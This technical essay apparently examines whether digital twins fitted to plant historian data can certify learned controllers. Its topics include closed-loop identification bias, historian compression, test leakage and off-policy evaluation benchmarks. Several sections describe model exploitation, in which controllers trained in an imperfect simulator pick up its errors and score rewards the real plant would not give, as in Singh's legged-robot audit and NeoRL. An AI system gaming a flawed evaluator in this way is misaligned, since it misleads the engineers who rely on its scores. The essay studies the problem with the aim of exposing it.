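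The equation comes from comparing runs in which the controller operates on the plant for k steps and in the twin from then on. With k = 0 the whole run takes place in the twin, and as k grows it approaches a run on the plant alone. Moving the switch one step later replaces one simulated transition with a real one and lowers the expected reward by γ^(k+1) times the average of g at that step. The right-hand side is the sum of all these changes.

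Suppose that g averages 0.01 in the covered region and 2 outside it, and that the controller spends 5 percent of its time outside. The overall average is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 2 \approx 0.11,$$

eleven times the error seen in the data. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 99, so the twin overstates the total reward by about 10.8, where the recorded rows would have suggested about 1. It takes very little time outside to do damage: half a percent, or seven minutes a day, would double the error. The value 2 is an assumption, and the historian can't replace it with a measurement. It could as well be 0.01, in which case the twin would be fine, or −2, in which case the twin would reject a good controller.

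The 5 percent is also unknown before a trial, because it is a share of time on the plant. Yu and colleagues swap the plant and the twin in the equation, so that errors are weighted by time spent in the twin. Engineers can measure that time, but this version evaluates each error with the plant's value function, which they don't have. Both versions require knowing how the real plant responds to unfamiliar actions.

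### Why training in the twin makes this worse

A controller submitted for approval has usually already scored well in the twin, and selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high even if each is right on average, just as chance inflates the maximum of many boiler readings.

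Take n equally good controllers and give each a score equal to its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score then exceeds its true value on average by

$$\int v\; n\,F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\,dv,$$

where F(v) is the probability that a single error is below v and f is the corresponding density. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the formula and reproduces Smith and Winkler's values: 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. For 30 candidates the excess is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and for 100 the formula gives about 2.5.

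Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the effect. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the excess at 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, rather than the 0.22 first published, and at 0.21 when the values lie two standard deviations apart. Errors common to all candidates also matter less, because they don't affect which one wins, though they remain in the winner's score. Controllers tested in one twin probably share many errors, so 2.5 only illustrates the effect and isn't an estimate for any plant.

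Certification suffers more when the twin's scoring errors are larger for some controllers than for others. Suppose all 100 controllers are equally good on the plant, but 50 stay in the covered region, where the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 leave it, where the standard deviation is 1. The winner will almost certainly be one of the 50 that leave, and its score will be about 2.2 too high. Selection therefore favours controllers that go where the twin is least reliable. Running the winner again in the same twin won't reveal the problem, because the twin makes the same error every time.

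Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate, giving less weight to less reliable scores. That requires knowing how unreliable each score is. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions should come from, which is hard to answer for conditions outside the record.

Training goes further than choosing from a list, because the algorithm changes the controller step by step in whatever direction raises the predicted reward, whether or not the plant would deliver it. The result is usually called *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real system ranks them the other way round. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that this is practically unavoidable once the set of possible policies is large. The exceptions are models that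 rank all policies correctly and cases in which all policies are equally good in one of the two systems. The theorem establishes only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that training will find one or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which larger reversals cannot occur.

### A robot that had never fallen

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of the simulation lemma) documents a case involving the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The published recording contains ten 20-second walks, and the robot never falls. In a simulated run, the robot falls only if a second network, trained on recorded states, predicts a fall.

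Singh trained simulators of this design, trained walking controllers inside them, and then ran the controllers in a separate physics model of the robot. Every simulator that Singh had trained from scratch produced controllers that made the robot fall over or stand still. A simulator trained on data without falls has little basis for penalising the movements that lead to one, so controller training can settle on movements that would topple the robot.

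Singh also took the model's released version, which did produce walking controllers, and trained 18 copies a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed.

Exploitation may not explain all of these failures. Singh's main training set had 7,991 transitions, compared with the 6 million reported for the original model, so some of the simulators may have been poor. Singh also built the physics model by hand and ran nothing on a real robot. But the result does show that controllers can fall even when prediction error on recorded motion is low.

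Controllers do not always exploit model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that its controller was protected by looking only a few steps ahead and replanning from the real state at every step, but a day-long approval rollout has neither protection.

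### Errors the twin can still expose

The two-plants argument does not apply inside the covered region, because plants that differ there produce different rows. Suppose the operators had run the water heater with u = −0.5y for half the year. During that half, the outlet temperature would follow 0.375y + d in heater A and 0.825y + d in heater B, and a twin that also received the inlet temperature could tell them apart.

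Suppose someone proposes a learned controller that applies u = −0.5y all year to spare the valve. The controller stays within recorded conditions, and in the cold spell with d = −1.7, a well-fitted twin would predict an outlet 2.7 K too cold. The engineers would be right to reject it. They could also catch a controller that switched between the two recorded rules at the wrong times. The additional rows would still not distinguish heater A from heater C, because nobody would yet have raised the steam flow more than 0.024 kg/s above normal.

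## What does a plant historian leave out?

A historian can hold ten years of temperatures and valve positions and still contain little information about how the valve affects the temperature. Plants run in steady conditions most of the time, emergencies are rare, and the database may discard part of each signal. Feedback causes the most misleading gap, because a twin trained on the data can predict recorded temperatures well and still get the direction of the steam valve's effect wrong.

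### Steady running and rare events

A well-run plant stays near its set points, so most rows of its historian resemble one another. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control*, describe this as an obstacle to training controllers on recorded data. The data have to represent the process well, but industrial processes mostly run under basic controllers that hold them steady.

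In *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015) searched 37 months of data from 195 control loops at a chemical plant owned by Perstorp, a Swedish company. They searched about 1.15 billion samples for stretches in which something had changed enough to show how the process responds. Their program dropped 158,186 closed-loop stretches at the first check because the set point had not noticeably moved.

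Emergencies are rarer still. If a failure happens once in ten years on average, a one-year record has about a 90 percent chance of containing no example of it. A single half-hour example would fill 30 of the water heater's 525,600 rows, too few to have much effect on a model fitted to minimise average error. Those rows may also show mainly what the shutdown system did after it took over from the ordinary controller. Data cleaning can also remove such rows. The grinding study discarded every reading outside the operating limits before fitting its network.

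### How feedback reverses the sign

*Closed-loop data* are recorded while a controller or operator is reacting to the plant's outputs. Engineers usually have this kind of data because they collect it during normal operation, according to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), which mentions production plants, heating systems and water supply.

A simplified version of the water heater shows what can go wrong. The heater is invented, so its figures below come from arithmetic on these equations and not from any plant:

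$$y(t) = 0.5\,u(t-1) + v(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.8\,y(t), \qquad v(t) = 0.95\,v(t-1) + e(t).$$

This heater responds fully to a change in steam within one minute. As with heater A, an extra 0.01 kg/s of steam eventually warms the outlet by 0.5 K. The term v is the deviation the outlet would have if nobody adjusted the steam. It follows the inlet temperature. Each minute, v keeps 95 percent of its previous value and e adds a new random change.

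The simplest twin is y(t) = βu(t−1), with β fitted by least squares. The true value of β is 0.5, but the fit gives −1.11, so the twin predicts that steam cools the water.

This happens because the disturbance lasts longer than the controller's reaction to it. When the inlet is warm, the outlet gets warm and the controller cuts the steam. A minute later the inlet is still warm and the cut has removed only part of the excess, so the outlet is still warm. In the historian, low steam flow therefore tends to come just before warm water.

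To get the number, write b for the true gain, k for the controller's gain and φ for the persistence of the disturbance. Substituting the controller into the heater's equation and eliminating v gives

$$y(t) = (\varphi - bk)\,y(t-1) + \varphi bk\,y(t-2) + e(t).$$

Multiplying by y(t−1) and averaging gives an equation for ρ, the correlation between one minute's temperature and the next: ρ = (φ − bk) + φbkρ. With b = 0.5, k = 0.8 and φ = 0.95, ρ is 0.55/0.62, or about 0.89. Since u(t−1) = −ky(t−1), the fitted gain is

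$$\beta = -\frac{\rho}{k} = -\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\varphi - bk}{1 - bk\varphi} \approx -1.11, \qquad R^2 = \rho^2 \approx 0.79.$$

These values are for an unlimited number of rows, so a longer record doesn't change them. The error depends on φ. If the disturbance had no persistence (φ = 0), the regression would return the correct 0.5. Once φ exceeds bk, here 0.4, the estimate has the wrong sign. As φ approaches 1, the estimate approaches −1/k = −1.25, the negative inverse of the controller's gain, so with a slow disturbance the fit mostly describes the controller.

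The R² of 0.79 does not show that the fitted gain is wrong. On the same rows, predictions made with the true gain, 0.5u(t−1), have an R² of −0.87, which is worse than always predicting the set point, because they ignore the drift in v. An engineer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on recorded data would reject the one with the true gain.

Statisticians have long known that regression can fail in this way. *Use and Abuse of Regression* (Box, 1966) restates the conditions under which least squares gives unbiased estimates. The errors must have zero mean and equal variance and be uncorrelated, and the explanatory variables must be known constants. On the heater, the errors are the values of v, which are strongly correlated, and the steam flow depends on earlier errors. *Quality Quandaries* (Box, 1996) says that a regression fitted to "happenstance data", which arise without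 a planned experiment, may predict a series usefully but be "totally misleading" about causes.

Suppose the engineers now tune a controller on this twin. They choose an integral controller, which keeps changing the steam for as long as any deviation remains, and they want it to halve the deviation each minute. Because extra steam cools the water in the twin, the controller adds steam when the outlet is too warm:

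$$u(t) = u(t-1) + \frac{0.5\,y(t)}{1.11}.$$

In the twin, the next deviation is y − 0.5y = 0.5y, as intended. On the heater, after a constant disturbance, it is y + 0.5 × 0.5y/1.11, or about 1.23y, so a deviation of 0.1 K grows past the 2 K limit within 15 minutes.

The table gives the factor that multiplies the outlet's distance from its resting temperature each minute, with the disturbance held constant. The distance grows if the factor is above 1 or below −1, and a negative factor means the outlet temperature swings from one side of the resting temperature to the other.

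| Controller | In the twin | On the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller, u = −0.8y | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Learned controller, u = −1.6y | 1.77 | −0.8 |
| Integral controller tuned on the twin | 0.5 | 1.23 |

An approval test run in this twin would pass the integral controller, which is unstable on the heater, and reject u = −1.6y, which would cut the typical deviation by 16 percent compared with the old controller.

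### Why adding the past temperature does not help

The obvious repair is to give the twin the last temperature as well and fit y(t) = ay(t−1) + cu(t−1). But in the historian u(t−1) is always exactly −0.8y(t−1), so the prediction reduces to (a − 0.8c)y(t−1), and the rows determine only that

$$a - 0.8c = 0.887.$$

Three pairs that satisfy this equation are a = 0.887 and c = 0, which means steam has no effect; a = 0 and c = −1.11; and a = 1.287 and c = 0.5. All three make the same prediction for every row. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would give c ≈ −0.43 if the penalty were light, which still has the wrong sign. In a neural network, the choice depends on details such as the starting weights. Requiring c to be positive would exclude models that reverse the valve's effect but still allow any positive gain.

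Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give this as a basic example of a system that closed-loop data cannot identify. In the notation above, adding any number γ to c and 0.8γ to a leaves every prediction unchanged. Heaters A and B in the two-plants argument differ in this way, with γ = 1.5. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help, because whatever the gain is, a and c can still be changed together without affecting the predictions. They also show that when a linear controller has fixed settings and no noise of its own, engineers cannot tell from the recorded data whether the system was identifiable. That depends on the system's true order (roughly, how many past values matter), which the engineers have to know from elsewhere.

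With that knowledge, closed-loop data can be enough. Suppose the engineers know that only the last minute's steam matters and that the disturbance keeps a fixed share φ of its value each minute. The two coefficients in the equation for y(t) then give φ − 0.8b = 0.55 and 0.8φb = 0.38. The true solution is b = 0.5 and φ = 0.95. The other solution, b = −1.19 and φ = −0.4, requires an inlet temperature that tends to switch between too warm and too cold every minute, so an engineer can dismiss it.

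The gain can be recovered here because the model includes a correct description of the disturbance, called the noise model. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between input and noise and show how to set up the noise model to avoid it. In an example from a Linköping University lecture, a model with the correct orders for both plant and noise yields an accurate estimate under feedback. *Closed-loop identification revisited*, also from 1999, places the common methods in a single framework.

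So data recorded under feedback can still be useful. But if the twin is a flexible network that receives many past temperatures and steam flows, the historian's data cannot be used to separate the effects of the temperatures from those of the steam flows.

### Reasons that no sensor records

Operators also act on things that the historian doesn't store, such as a noise from a pump or a call from another part of the plant. Suppose the heater is in manual mode, and a colleague upstream phones whenever colder water is coming. The operator adds enough steam to cancel 80 percent of the effect. If the cold water alone would lower the outlet by 1 K, the operator raises u by 1.6, and the outlet falls by 0.2 K. The historian shows more steam followed by slightly colder water, an apparent gain of −0.125. An operator who cancelled the disturbance perfectly would leave a record in which steam appears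 to have no effect.

Past temperatures can't correct this, because the operator responds to a phone call that the historian doesn't record, and does so before the temperature changes. Q-learning on the same rows would also associate extra steam with cold water, so the learned controller and the twin could agree and both be wrong.

Some unexplained valve movements are harmless. In Gustavsson and colleagues' theory, an independent disturbance inside the controller works like a deliberate test signal. The data are therefore useful when an operator nudges the valve out of impatience, but can be misleading when the operator is well informed. It is often impossible to tell from the valve positions alone which kind of operator was on shift.

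### What storage removes

Many historians compress signals before archiving them. One common method is a deadband, which GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression* describes as a setting that ignores changes within a band around the last reported value. Control Global, a trade publication, notes that the historian records a measurement that stays within the band as a flat line, and that plants may keep a 10-second sample rate and a 1 percent threshold "for no reason except habit". With a 0.5 K deadband on the heater's outlet temperature, the outlet could drift up by 0.4 K and the controller could cut the steam by 0.0032 kg/s while the stored temperature stayed constant.

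Another method is swinging-door compression, which *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) examines in detail. It places one pivot a fixed distance above the last archived value and another the same distance below. A line from each pivot, the "doors", encloses the new values as they arrive. When the doors would have to open wider than parallel to include the next value, the historian archives the value before it and starts again from there. Anyone who later requests the data gets straight lines between the archived points.

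Thornhill and colleagues tested compression on three recorded liquid flows from BP, each with nearly three hours of 10-second samples. The compression factor is the original storage size divided by the compressed size. At a factor of 10, the reconstruction missed some swings of an oscillating flow and lost much of the randomness of a noisy one. Compression also shifted the means and reduced the variances. Two of the three signals passed a test for linearity when uncompressed and at factors of 2 and 3, but failed it at 4. As a rule of thumb, they accept factors up to 3, with caution. In a data set from Celanese Canada, only five of the 21 signals met this limit, and the highest factor was 93.8.

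Compression can also make a twin look better than it is. In the BP data, it raised the Harris index, a measure of how predictable a controller's remaining errors are, because straight segments are easy to predict. On a straight line, the next value equals the last value plus the last change, so a twin that receives two past temperatures can predict it without any information about steam. The slope of the line also depends on the archived point at its far end, which the plant had not yet reached. If the engineers take their test rows from the same compressed archive, those rows also contain this information from the future.

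In the heater example, storage errors determine which of the equally well-fitting models the regression selects. If the historian stores the steam flow exactly but adds an independent rounding error to the temperature, the steam flow becomes the better record of the true temperature, because the controller computed the flow from it. A regression on both then gives the steam flow the whole coefficient, −1.11. If the rounding error is in the steam flow instead, the fitted effect of steam is zero. Real compression errors are not independent, so the result on a plant would be less clear-cut, but the storage settings could still influence the fitted gain.

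Hourly averaging removes the order of events within each hour, but mean steam and mean temperature still satisfy u = −0.8y. Regressing mean temperature on mean steam gives a gain of −1.25 with an R² of 1, because the averages follow the controller's equation exactly. Gustavsson and colleagues show more generally that a method returns the inverse of the feedback if it does not require the input to act before the output.

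It is hard to say how much of this still affects plants. Thornhill and colleagues already saw cheaper storage leading to uncompressed historians, and Bittencourt and colleagues describe uncompressed storage as common. But GE Vernova's *About Collector and Archive Compression* still advises against storing "redundant or non-varying data values", and *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025), from Saudi Aramco, still treats storage cost as a reason to compress. Engineers can check their own data for straight-line compression. Samples within a straight segment change by a constant amount, so counting the places where that amount changes gives an estimate of how many points the historian archived.

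### Stretches that do carry information

Historians also include periods after somebody changed something, and these can distinguish plants that otherwise look the same in the data. For example, half a year with the controller retuned to u = −0.5y would distinguish heaters A and B. On the simplified heater, the same change reveals the gain if the twin receives the last temperature and the steam flows of the last two minutes. The half-year under the old controller gives a − 0.8c = 0.55 and the half-year under the new one gives a − 0.5c = 0.70, so c is 0.5, the true gain. Gustavsson and colleagues prove more generally that two suitably different linear controllers are enough for a plant with as many inputs as outputs. The model must still describe the disturbance properly. If the twin lacks the steam flow from two minutes ago, the same data give a gain of 0.10, which has the right sign but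 is a fifth of the true size.

Set-point changes help in a more gradual way. Let f be the share of the steam flow's variance that comes from the controller's reaction to disturbances, with set-point changes unrelated to the disturbances causing the rest. The simple regression on the last steam flow then gives

$$\beta = 0.5 - 1.61f.$$

With a constant set point, f is 1 and β is −1.11. The sign becomes correct only when f falls below 0.31, so set-point changes would have to cause more than two thirds of the variance. Bittencourt and colleagues give a general formula for the squared bias at each frequency:

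$$|B|^2 = |H_0 - H_\theta|^2\cdot\frac{\gamma_0}{\Phi_u}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u}.$$

H₀ describes how the real disturbance develops and H_θ how the model describes it, so a correct noise model makes the bias zero. γ₀ is the variance of the random changes that drive the disturbance, Φ_u measures how strongly the input moves at that frequency, and Φ_u^e is the part of Φ_u caused by disturbances. The last fraction plays the same role as f. With a constant set point it equals 1, and the bias can then be reduced only by improving the noise model or by letting disturbances move the input more. The latter often conflicts with good control. Bittencourt and colleagues add from experience that identification with a constant set point "very rarely leads to useful models".

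Their search program, which extends a 2011 conference paper by Peretzki and the same co-authors, therefore looks only for set-point changes in automatic mode and valve movements in manual mode. After finding a step, it checks that the output varied and that the data can determine a model's coefficients without magnifying small errors too much. Finally, it tests for Granger causality, meaning that past inputs and outputs together predict the output better than past outputs alone. In one stretch of data from a temperature loop, the valve had barely moved and an outside disturbance had caused the variation. This stretch passed the other checks but failed the Granger test.

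The program found all the stretches in which Perstorp's engineers were known to have run experiments, and models built from those stretches closely matched the engineers' own. It marked about 1.45 percent of the samples as possibly useful. About 99 percent of these came from the 58 flow loops, whose set points changed often, as calculated by multiplying the published numbers of intervals by their average lengths. The 50 temperature loops yielded 113 intervals of 17 to 19 minutes on average, for a total of about 33 hours, or 40 minutes per loop in three years.

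Forty minutes of data with clear steps can be enough to estimate one gain in one operating condition, but not how that gain changes with season, load and equipment wear. The search finds little usable data partly because it skips all periods with a constant set point and treats each loop separately. *Data Mining Techniques Applied to Historical Data of Industrial Processes* (Santo, 2020) covers the search in plants with several interacting variables.

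Finding a stretch also doesn't prove that it shows cause and effect. The operator who adds steam after a phone call would produce manual steps that help predict the temperature, so the stretch could pass the final test even though the gain estimated from it is wrong. Shift logs or a conversation with the operators might reveal the problem.

Another approach is to use ordinary data but limit where the model is applied. The chemical engineer John MacGregor has long argued for latent-variable models of historical process data. Such a model replaces many correlated measurements with the few combinations of them that varied in the data, and engineers can restrict its use to changes along those combinations. In a large plant with varied operation, this may still leave worthwhile room to improve the process, but the water heater's record contains only one such combination.

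## Is held-out plant data an independent test?

Held-out rows are independent of the twin in that the fitting algorithm never used them. But they may come from the same month, sensors and operating policy as the training rows, in which case a test on them misses any error caused by what the two sets share. The errors a test can reveal depend on what changed in the plant between the training data and the test data.

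### Five grades of test data

| Test data | Errors it can expose | What it still shares with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the training period | Memorising of individual rows | Weather, upsets, sensor faults, equipment, operating policy |
| A later period | Wear, drift, sensors that someone has since recalibrated | Operating policy, and usually the range of conditions |
| Another season or feedstock | Relationships that hold for only one kind of disturbance | Operating policy, so state and action still move together |
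| A period under a different operating policy | Confusion between the valve's effect and the controller's reaction | Sensors, equipment, and every action that neither policy tried |
| A sister plant | Errors tied to one plant's sensors, wear and habits | Design, and often the controller settings |

This order is only rough. Data from a sister plant that also runs u = −0.8y is a weaker test than data from the original plant under a retuned controller. A failure on the sister plant's data is also hard to interpret, because the plants themselves may differ.

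Some of these grades can be calculated for the simplified water heater, whose least-squares twin had the wrong sign, predicting that steam cools the water. The table below gives the mean squared error of one-minute predictions, divided by the variance of y in the test period, so that always predicting the set point scores 1. In the changed season, the inlet temperature fluctuates faster, and its effect keeps 80 percent of its value from one minute to the next instead of 95 percent. Under the changed policy, the controller applies u = −0.5y. All figures follow from the heater's equations and assume unlimited rows of data.

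| Model | Same loop, later period | Changed season | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-sign twin | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| True gain, no disturbance model | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.52 |
| Persistence (next value equals current value) | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| True gain with the original disturbance model | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

On data from the same loop, the wrong-sign twin beats the model with the true gain, as before. The changed season more than triples the twin's error, but the twin still beats persistence, so the engineer could reasonably conclude that the season was just harder to predict. The twin does clearly worse than persistence only under the changed policy, and even there it beats the model that has the true gain but ignores the disturbance.

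A change of policy allows a better test than scoring rows. The engineer can use the twin to predict how the retuning changed the outlet's behaviour, then compare the prediction with the record. When driven by independent random errors of a fixed size, the wrong-sign twin predicts that going from u = −0.8y to u = −0.5y cuts the typical deviation by 45 percent, but on the heater the deviation rises by 11 percent. The comparison also exposes a twin in which steam has no effect, because that twin predicts no change, even though its one-minute error under the new policy is 0.16, as good as persistence.

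### Leakage between neighbouring samples

*Leakage* means that information about the test data reaches the model during training. In a 2023 survey, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found it in published research from 17 fields. Two of the forms they describe matter for plant historian data: training on data from after the test period, and test samples that depend on training samples.

A random split of historian rows puts overlapping windows, and parts of the same upset, in both the training and test sets. If the twin receives the last 30 one-minute readings, two windows that start a minute apart share 29 of them. If an upset lasted half an hour and the engineers hold out a random fifth of the rows, about 24 minutes of the upset stay in the training set. The test then measures how well the twin fills gaps in an upset it was partly trained on, but the engineers need to know how well it would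 handle the next one.

Splitting the data by date, with a gap between the training and test periods at least as long as the model's input window, removes this form of leakage. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) splits two years of records from the Avedøre treatment plant near Copenhagen by date, fits a neural-network twin to the first 70 percent and tests it on the rest.

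Their test set is smaller than it looks, though. They scored the twin on 10,000 windows of 1,000 steps each, but the test period contains only about 272,000 steps, enough for at most 272 windows that don't overlap. The confidence intervals they report for a similar sample are very narrow and probably overstate the precision of the results. They also used only windows with no missing readings, which made up 4.4 percent of the candidates. Readings at this plant tend to be missing during particular phases of the process, so this rule may have excluded some of the less usual operation.

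### Equally good scores, different behaviour

Even without leakage, a test score may not single out one model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The water heater has this problem because every pair of coefficients with a − 0.8c = 0.887 gives identical predictions.

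Later work on control found a similar gap between a model's test score and its usefulness. In Singh's robot study, simulators that predicted better than the original often produced controllers that failed. For *NeoRL*, a benchmark meant to resemble data from working systems, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) fitted several models to each data set, kept the one with the lowest error on separate test data, and trained a controller inside it. The new controller beat the old one on 15 of 51 tasks, but on none of the 18 tasks that used two of the simulated robots. On one of those 18 tasks, it scored −89, while the old controller scored 9,020. Qin and colleagues attribute such results to model exploitation.

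However, the same method beat the old controller on seven of the nine tasks built to imitate industrial equipment such as gas turbines. A twin with a low test error may therefore be useful, but the owner can't tell from that error whether it is. The figures are somewhat inflated, because Qin and colleagues chose the training settings by trying the controllers in the true simulator.

### Long rollouts

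Small errors can add up over the hundreds of steps in an approval rollout. In the wastewater study, the best model's error grew by 33 percent between 100 and 1,000 steps, and the errors of two simpler versions grew by 54 and 65 percent. One training term makes a long prediction agree with two shorter ones joined together. Removing it had almost no effect on the error at 100 steps but raised it by 11.7 percent at 1,000, so a test on short predictions could not have shown that the term mattered.

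Simethy and colleagues also compared the long rollouts with persistence. For ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, the twin outperformed persistence for all 1,000 steps, or about 33 hours. For nitrous oxide and suspended solids, it did not meet their standard for a useful forecast. These separate results are much more informative than an average score.

But a rollout on recorded data gives the twin the control actions that the plant actually took, and under feedback those actions contain information about the outputs the twin is supposed to predict. The wrong-sign heater twin uses only the recorded steam flow, which always equals −0.8 times the recorded temperature, so its error is 0.21 after a minute and still 0.21 after a day. If the controller chooses its own actions inside the rollout, the twin no longer receives this information, but the simulated temperatures also stop following the recorded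 ones minute by minute, and engineers have to compare averages and swings instead.

The wastewater plant may show the same effect. It adjusts its treatment according to measured ammonium, nitrate and oxygen. When Simethy and colleagues raised the oxygen set point by 0.2 mg/L in the twin, predicted ammonium rose by 1.4 mg/L after 300 steps in one test window and by 0.5 mg/L in another. When they lowered the set point, predicted ammonium fell. Bacteria need oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrate, so more oxygen would usually be expected to reduce ammonium. Simethy and colleagues point to the plant's alternating phases, in which the response can vary, and warn that the twin has learned associations, not causes. A plant that increases aeration when ammonium is high would produce the same pattern in its records. Simethy and colleagues chose these two windows partly because the twin's rollout matched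 the recorded data well there.

### Scoring a controller on another controller's data

All of these tests concern the twin. Off-policy evaluation tries to skip it and estimate the new controller's performance directly from data recorded under the old one. The basic estimate, called importance sampling, takes n recorded runs with total rewards G₁ to Gₙ and weights each of them:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i.$$

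Here the weight wᵢ is the probability of the run's actions under the new controller π divided by their probability under the operating policy π_β. Bloor and colleagues write the probability of a run as a product of terms for the controller's choices and terms for the plant's responses. The plant is the same under both controllers, so its terms cancel in the ratio. The method is attractive because it needs no model of the plant, so errors in a twin can't affect it.

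It does need overlap. Wherever the new controller might take an action, the old one must have had some chance of taking it too:

$$\pi(u\mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_\beta(u\mid x) > 0.$$

The water heater's historian has practically no such overlap, and some randomness in the old controller would help less than one might hope. Suppose both controllers add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the steam flow, and their intended flows differ by δ at every step. After T steps, n recorded runs are worth only about

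$$n\,e^{-T\delta^2/\sigma^2}$$

runs of the new controller. With δ a tenth of σ, a year's 8,760 one-hour runs are worth about 4,800, which is plenty. For runs of a day, the factor is about one in 1.8 million, and the year's 365 runs are worth practically nothing. At a deviation of 0.5 K, the two heater controllers differ by 0.004 kg/s. For δ to be a tenth of σ, the noise would have to be 0.04 kg/s, well above the largest steam deviation on record.

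In a plant, π_β is also rarely known. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that online shops and music services can easily log the probability of each choice because software makes it. An operator who reacts to a phone call logs no probability, and a fixed controller has only one possible action in each state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which studies ranked recommendations, finds that bias becomes the main source of error when the old policy is deterministic. More data from the same policy does not remove this bias.

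The common alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, learns the new controller's value by moving Q(x, u) towards r + γQ(x′, π(x′)). It doesn't divide by π_β, so it always returns a number. But it evaluates Q at π(x′), the action the new controller would take, and if nobody ever took that action, the estimate depends on extrapolation, just as the twin's does.

### How well such estimates rank controllers

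To approve a controller, an engineer needs to know at least whether it is better than the alternatives. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of estimating a controller's value from recorded data. Their benchmark, DOPE, provides recorded data and between 10 and 96 controllers for each simulated task. They ran each controller at least 1,000 times to establish its true value, then compared the estimates with that value. One of the six methods runs the controller in a neural network fitted to the data, which is how engineers use a data-driven twin to approve a controller.

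Half of the benchmark has nearly ideal data, which learning algorithms generated by trying many actions. The candidate controllers in this half were trained on the same data, so they tend to stay close to it. The other half has narrower or less suitable data, and its controllers came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation between the controllers' estimated and true order of 0.69 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

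On the ideal half, a fitted model scored best on all three measures, well ahead of importance sampling. This is real evidence in favour of twins, from a case where the evaluator and controller shared all their data. Sharing data does little harm if the data cover what the controller will do. On the other half, no method was reliable across data sets. When the best fitted model failed, it gave all controllers similar values, so a bad controller would have looked about as good as a good one.

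NeoRL comes closer to plant conditions because its data come from nearly deterministic controllers of low, medium or high quality. In the 2021 version, Qin and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation to rank hundreds of controllers on nine data sets from a simulated walking robot. The average rank correlation was −0.005. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the top-ranked controller scored 0.09 on average, compared with 0.43 for a random choice. It did worse than a random choice on all nine data sets, as one would expect if fitted Q-evaluation tends to rank highest the controllers whose value it overestimates most.

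Qin, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 tasks in the 2022 version of *NeoRL*. They chose among the candidates that each learning method produced by using held-out test data from a controller that had supplied none of the training data. The table gives average ranks among ten entries, where 1 is the best.

| Entry | Chosen in the true simulator | Chosen by fitted Q-evaluation | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
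|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Imitation of the old controller | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |

Conservative Q-learning could produce good controllers, but the offline estimates couldn't identify them, and on average the owner would have done better to keep the old controller. Testing on held-out data from an unseen controller didn't solve this problem, perhaps because that controller performed much like the ones in the training data and explored just as little. Most learning methods also improved little when the number of recorded runs rose from 1,000 to 10,000. By comparison, Qin and colleagues note that a power network whose records are split by weeks yields about 52 runs a year.

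Newer benchmarks are closer to industrial conditions. Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *NeoRL-2*, built seven simulated tasks with delays, outside disturbances and very conservative data from control systems, and found that current methods often struggle to beat the controller that collected the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the best result on four of the seven. This is progress in training controllers, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could have recognised the good ones from the data alone.

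*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses rollouts in a learned model to rank controllers on 15 of the DOPE data sets, and notes that such a model must generalise across all the states and actions the controllers might reach. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests a different generative model on ten controllers per task. Like DOPE, it measured its success by running every controller in the true environment. A plant owner can't do this, so can't know whether the rank correlation at the plant is nearer 0.69 or zero.

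### What shadow mode adds

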